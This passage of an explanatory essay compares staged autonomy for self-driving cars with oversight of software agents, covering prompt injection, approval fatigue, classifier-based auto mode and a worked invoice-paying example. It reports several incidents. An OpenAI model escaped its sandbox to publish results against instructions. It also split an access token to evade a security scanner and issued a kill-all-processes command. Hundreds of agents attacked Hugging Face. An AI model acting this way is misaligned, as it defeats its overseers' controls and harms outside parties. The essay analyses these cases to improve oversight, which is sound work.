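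One remedy is to make the company show that people in the attendant's position can take over in time. It could stage 200 lane closures on a test track for ordinary owners who have been using the system for several hours. If the owners steer away in time in 190 of the closures, an owner who hits a road worker has failed at something most people manage. If they do so in only 90, the company knew or should have known that supervision wouldn't work, and a court should not let it reduce its payment by blaming the owner.

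The EU's approach needs no such test. If the car is defective, the manufacturer pays the victim in full and then has to pursue the attendant for a share. A token human therefore gives the manufacturer almost no protection, because most attendants can't pay much.

An attendant who prevents crashes still saves the company money, because the company pays for fewer crashes. Companies may object that this liability discourages them from keeping attendants at all, but only attendants who prevent very little become less valuable, and those attendants were providing legal protection rather than safety.

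### The four questions at each stage

The table applies the rules to the crash in the closed lane. For offences and authorisation in Britain, it uses the rules that Parliament has passed, although they were not yet fully in force in late 2026.

| Stage | Who commits an offence? | Who compensates the worker? | Who reimburses whom? | Who can lose permission? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant supervision, United States | The supervising human, if careless enough | The employer of a safety driver; for a customer's car, the driver and, if the car is defective, the manufacturer | An employer might reclaim money from its driver; in Florida, a manufacturer generally pays only its own share | A company that tests with safety drivers; a Level 2 feature needs no permit in California |
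| Takeover on request, Britain | Nobody for the driving before the transition period ends; afterwards possibly the user-in-charge, unless the car failed to respond safely | The car's insurer | The insurer can claim from the manufacturer or anyone else who is liable | The authorised entity |
| Remote attendant, Britain | Usually nobody for the driving; the authorised entity or the operator faces civil sanctions | The car's insurer | The insurer can claim from the entity, the operator or anyone else who is liable | The authorised entity, the operator or both |
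| Remote attendant, California | Possibly a remote driver; if the car drives itself, the manufacturer can receive a notice of noncompliance | The company, if its staff were negligent or the car was defective | The company can claim from a contractor or supplier, depending on their contract | The permit holder |
| Nobody involved in the decision, Britain | Nobody for the driving; a company or manager who hid safety information | The car's insurer | The insurer can claim from the entity or anyone else who is liable | The authorised entity, and the operator if it broke its own duties |
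| Nobody involved in the decision, California | Nobody for the driving; the manufacturer can receive a notice of noncompliance | The company, if the worker proves negligence or a defect | The company can claim from a supplier whose part failed | The permit holder |

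## Applying the scheme to software agents

A safety driver takes over by grabbing the steering wheel, and a doctor in the first phase of Utah's pilot can stop a prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. A software agent has no built-in point where a person can step in. Whoever deploys it has to decide which tools and accounts it can use, when it must stop and consult someone, and what should happen to half-finished work.

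### The operating domain

An agent's operating domain is everything it can read or change. It depends on the agent's tools (the programs and services it can call), the accounts it can log in to, and any limits on money, quantity or time. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, describes the domain of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. By default, it could read files but needed the user's approval to edit them or run commands. It could write only to the folder where the user had started it and any subfolders.

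A limit works best if the agent lacks the means to break it. An agent can misread an instruction to spend at most $1,000, but it can't overdraw a card with a $1,000 limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists this approach among controls for agents at banks. It also warns that an agent's login may let it change records even though the bank's written policy limits it to read-only access.

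Text in an agent's domain can contain instructions, which is rarely a problem on roads. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in material the agent has to process, such as an e-mail that tells it to forward the user's messages. Anyone who can e-mail the user can therefore try to steer an agent that reads the inbox.

An agent, unlike a robotaxi, may also look for a way out of its domain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used inside the company, that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest rules called for submissions on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox,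 the closed-off environment in which it ran, and submitted the results to GitHub. People therefore need to test an agent's boundary by actively trying to break it.

### The takeover request

An agent can request help in its own words, but only if it recognises what it doesn't know. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it asks whether it should look up the company's expense policy.

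The surrounding software can also pause the agent, regardless of how uncertain the agent is. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products do this. Some require the user to approve every action. Others require approval once, for a whole plan, or let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and require approval only for actions outside it. Some products also let the user edit an action before approving it.

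Time is less of a problem than in a car, because most agents can wait an hour for an answer without hurting anyone, but understanding the request is harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. The prompts showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. A better request would name the files that the command will delete or the account that will receive a payment.

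### The safe state

A software agent that stops can leave a transaction half done, just as a stopped car can block a lane. The table shows what happens if an agent that pays bills stops partway.

| Last step completed | What it leaves behind | What should happen next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched the bill to an order | Nothing has changed | Start again |
| Scheduled a payment at the bank | A payment that will go out by itself | Cancel it or hand it to a person |
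| Sent the payment | The money has gone, but the accounts show the bill as unpaid | Check with the bank, then update the accounts |
| Updated the accounts | A finished transaction | Nothing |

The case in the third row is the most dangerous. If the agent restarts and checks only the company's accounts, it will pay the bill again. Programmers can prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a second payment with the same reference.

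A safe state therefore requires more than an off-switch. Before an agent works without approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence that the whole system can halt dangerous actions, limit the damage, preserve important data, roll back changes and recover. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with programming agents, recommends checkpoints that let people undo unwanted effects, so they don't have to catch every problem beforehand.

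### Undoing an action and undoing its consequences

Many schemes give agents more freedom when their actions are reversible. Zheng and colleagues, who designed ExxonMobil's permission levels, treat a change to stored program code as reversible and a command that controls a chemical process as irreversible. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, largely by how hard they are to undo. They treat drafting a memo as fully reversible, contacting a customer as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible.

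These labels can mislead because a person may be able to undo an action but not its consequences. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission that its model had made without permission. By then, other participants had seen and used the method, and six later record-setting entries cite the submission. Similarly, a company can restore a deleted customer record an hour later, but it may already have turned the customer away.

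A mistake can sometimes be corrected even when the action itself can't be reversed. A bank may be unable to recall a payment, but if the agent has overpaid an honest supplier by $200, the supplier can refund it. The same payment to a fraudster is a loss. A company should therefore ask who could act on the agent's mistake before the company notices it, and whether those people would help correct it.

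### What users do as they gain experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published one of the largest studies of how people supervise agents, which The Greek Courier reproduced as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Miles McCain and his colleagues studied interactive sessions with Claude Code and 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models.

New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between when the agent starts and when it stops.

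The researchers conclude that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and intervening instead of approving each step. The Decoder, however, wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The measure is also limited because it counts interruptions per turn, and turns differ in length. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions and an experienced user's contain 40, the new user interrupts once in 200 actions and the experienced user once in 444, less than half as often.

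Among the agents built by other companies, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The study classified 0.8% of all actions in the sample, about 8,000, as irreversible.

The study covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and software engineering accounts for almost half of the actions. Claude itself did the classifying, and the researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check it. They also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later. The differences between new and experienced users may partly reflect who keeps using the product.

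### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

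An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that reviewers are careless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Measuring attention requires planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Partway through a programming session with each of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

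Reviewers were more careful in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions one by one approved 96 of 238 (40%) that went beyond what the agent should have done. They stopped the other 60%, far more than Anthropic's testers did, but the tasks and errors differed, so the gap doesn't show which figure is typical. The same experiment also tested rules that participants wrote in advance. In its initial randomised sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than individual approval (interval 10 to 40), though only 16 participants wrote them.

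Asking people to make fewer but bigger decisions may help. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the higher rate shows more engagement but not necessarily better detection of danger.

### Replacing the approver with software

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second program, called a classifier, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In staged-release terms, this was a promotion for many users at once, because software took over most of the attendant's job.

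Anthropic had tested the classifier on the same dangerous commands as the testers.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding a human reviewer would have raised the total only to 943, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if human and software errors were independent, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise.

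This is good evidence that a tired human reviewer adds little, but weaker evidence that the classifier is safe, because Anthropic tested its own product with commands meant to look dangerous. The testers also had less to lose than they would have had on their own projects. Anthropic also reports that serious unintended harms were less common in real sessions with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). Those percentages cover only sessions its safety system had already flagged, and users may choose different modes for different work.

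Auto mode has its own demotion rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. The human then takes over when the agent is behaving unusually, possibly after hours of reviewing nothing, so the software should explain what it blocked before requesting the next approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable because someone who checks one major change a day is better placed than someone facing a fiftieth routine request.

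### Setting the tier from the approval log

Hsu and colleagues propose using reviewers' behaviour to determine an agent's tier. Their Agent Reliability Profile, a working draft dated September 2026, is a document for one agent at one financial institution. It states the agent's tier, its operating domain, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, sponsors the project.

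At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and requests help when it is uncertain. To claim T2, a bank has to show from its logs that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. Having an "approve" button in the software is not enough. If reviewers approve everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings. The bank then has to show how well the agent recognises when it needs help, and how long a person takes to respond and gain competent control.

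This avoids much of the problem with the driving levels, where a manufacturer's stated intention can decide whether a human counts as the driver. But reviewers can easily manipulate the log by waiting ten seconds before every click or changing a comma in every tenth proposal. Even an attentive reviewer will also reject little if the agent is excellent. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest planting incorrect proposals and intercepting them before they can do harm. If reviewers catch 60 out of 60 planted errors, their miss rate is probably below 5%, but only for errors like the planted ones.

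The draft also has three levels of evidence. An institution can describe its agent, test it, or have an independent assessor test it. The four parts of a profile can have different levels, and the lowest becomes the overall level. An agent with strong tests of its controls but weak evidence about its reviewers therefore gets a low overall level.

A profile expires, and in the draft's two main examples this happens after one month or when the model, the tools or the controls change materially, whichever comes first. Most of the scheme has not been tested in the field. Its designers don't know which patterns in a log reliably indicate careful review, or whether people's responses to planted errors predict their responses to real ones. They also want safeguards to stop employers from using the results to punish reviewers.

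### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues, who defined agent levels by the user's role, propose that a third-party body issue autonomy certificates to developers. Other developers and other agents would use a certificate to learn how independently an agent behaves. Feng and colleagues also propose a test of how little human help an agent needs, and its results could serve as evidence for a certificate.

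A certificate should lapse when the developer changes the model, the tools or the environment, because Feng and colleagues hold all three fixed when they compare levels. This makes a certificate for a general-purpose product hard to maintain, since one firm can connect the agent to a test database and another can connect it to a bank account. Hsu and colleagues avoid the problem by assessing each deployment separately, but that requires far more assessments. A certificate could cover the product's basic behaviour, and each firm could then test its own tools and reviewers.

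### OpenAI's pause and partial return

The model that submitted its work to GitHub was part of a limited internal trial at OpenAI. In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. An employee who approved actions one at a time might have accepted each step.

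OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of past situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

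In staged-release terms, the pause was a demotion, the replay was a promotion test, and limited access was a cautious return. The order was sensible, but outsiders have little evidence to examine. OpenAI published no catch rate and decided for itself whether the model had passed. It also replayed the same kind of failures it had used to build the safeguards. Waymo's researchers had a similar concern about testing new software on takeovers that engineers had already used to improve it.

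One of the missed actions also raises doubts about the severity ratings. The model issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, which did no damage because it timed out. An assessor would count running a red light as a driver's error even if the street was empty and no damage was done.

### When hundreds of agents act at once

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its later technical report.

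No person could have supervised those agents by approving their actions. If 700 agents each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 4,200 actions a minute. A reviewer who needs five seconds per action can check 12 a minute, so the company would need 350 reviewers. The requests would also tend to arrive together, as with robotaxis in a power cut.

At this scale, a human has to be able to stop the whole group, for example by revoking its network access. Software has to raise the alarm, because a person who looks at one agent at a time may not notice that hundreds are cooperating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the incident as one reason for strengthening its monitoring and containment.

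### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring or assessing creditworthiness, so that people can effectively oversee them. Those overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. Except for a narrow rule on biometric identification, the article doesn't require a person to approve every action or set how many people must check a result.

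These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Even then, the high-risk list would probably not cover most programming agents or an agent that pays a company's bills.

Hsu and colleagues criticise the Act for requiring human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy. Anthropic's researchers, however, warn against laws that prescribe a particular method of oversight, such as approval of every action. The results with planted errors support that warning. A law could instead require companies to measure how often their overseers catch mistakes, and let the companies choose the method.

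Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access in advance and decide which steps need human approval. In July, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published a reference model for finance, in which software checks an agent's identity, its delegated authority and the risk before an action goes ahead, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. In the United States, federal banking agencies left agentic AI out of their April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models, so banks have to rely on their broader risk practices.

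### An agent that pays invoices

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) argues that an agent's demonstrated reliability should determine when it gets more autonomy. An invented example shows what that could mean for a company that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a month. About 1,400 of them are for $1,000 or less and average $400.

| Stage | What the agent does | Limit | What the clerk does |
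| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Draft | Prepares payments but cannot reach the bank | None needed | Checks each invoice and enters the payment |
| 2. Approval | Enters payments at the bank, where they wait | $10,000 per payment | Approves or rejects every payment |
| 3. Delay | Schedules small payments for the next working day | $1,000 per payment, $40,000 a day | Can cancel before release, checks a random tenth, and approves larger payments |
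| 4. Independence | Sends small payments immediately | $1,000 per payment, $40,000 a day | Checks 100 random payments a month afterwards and approves larger payments |

At every stage, the agent pays only suppliers on an existing list and only to accounts on file. It has no tool for adding a supplier or changing bank details. It sends an invoice to the clerk if it doesn't match the order and delivery record, looks like a duplicate, or lists a new account for payment. The agent holds the payment until the clerk answers. It sends no payments on days when no clerk is working, so it can send at most $40,000 in small payments before someone is there to notice a problem.

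The clerk's approval screen shows the supplier, the amount, the account, the original order and the delivery record, as well as the agent's summary. The clerk approves at most 40 payments in a row before doing other work. The limit of 40 is a guess based on Anthropic's finding that reviewers had become much worse after 50 requests. Each month, the company plants 30 incorrect proposals, which its software blocks from reaching the bank.

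Before promoting the agent to Stage 2, the company interrupts it 200 times at different steps in a test copy of the bank's system. The agent must never make the same payment twice or leave a payment that nobody knows about.

**Promotion to Stage 3.** An accountant processes 600 small invoices without seeing the agent's answers. The agent's own answers, before any corrections by the clerk, must not include a wrong payment on any of these invoices. The company also submits 300 forged invoices, and the agent must not schedule payment for any of them. The clerks will still approve the larger payments, so they must catch at least 54 of the 60 planted errors over two months.

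With no errors in 600 invoices, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.5%. At that rate, the agent would make seven wrong payments a month, worth about $2,800. If suppliers refund four-fifths of the money, the company loses $560. Reviewing all 1,400 invoices at two minutes each takes 47 hours, or about $1,870 at $40 an hour, so the promotion is worthwhile even if the agent's error rate is at the upper limit. This calculation doesn't cover fraud, because a fraudster won't refund anything. The forged invoices and the fixed list of accounts have to cover that risk.

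To be promoted to Stage 4, the agent may make at most five wrong payments in its first 4,200 at Stage 3, which take about three months. The upper limit on its error rate is then 0.25%.

The company agrees on the conditions for demotion before the agent starts.

| Event | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A payment goes to an account that is not on file | The bank blocks the agent, which returns to Stage 1 until the company knows the cause |
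| The agent tries to use a forbidden tool or account | Return to Stage 1 and a check of earlier logs |
| Six or more wrong payments in a month | Return to Stage 2 |
| The supplier of the agent installs a new model, or the company adds a tool | Return to Stage 2 until the agent passes the tests for Stage 3 again |
| Clerks catch fewer than 24 of the month's 30 planted errors | A second clerk must also approve every payment above $1,000 |

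A good agent would rarely reach the threshold of six wrong payments. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would reach it in about one month in 300, while one with a rate of 1% would reach it in 99% of months. Both figures assume that the company finds every wrong payment when it compares its accounts with suppliers' statements at the end of the month.

The company may never need Stage 4. Suppliers commonly allow 30 days for payment, so a one-day delay does almost no harm, and it gives the clerk time to cancel a mistake before the money leaves the account.
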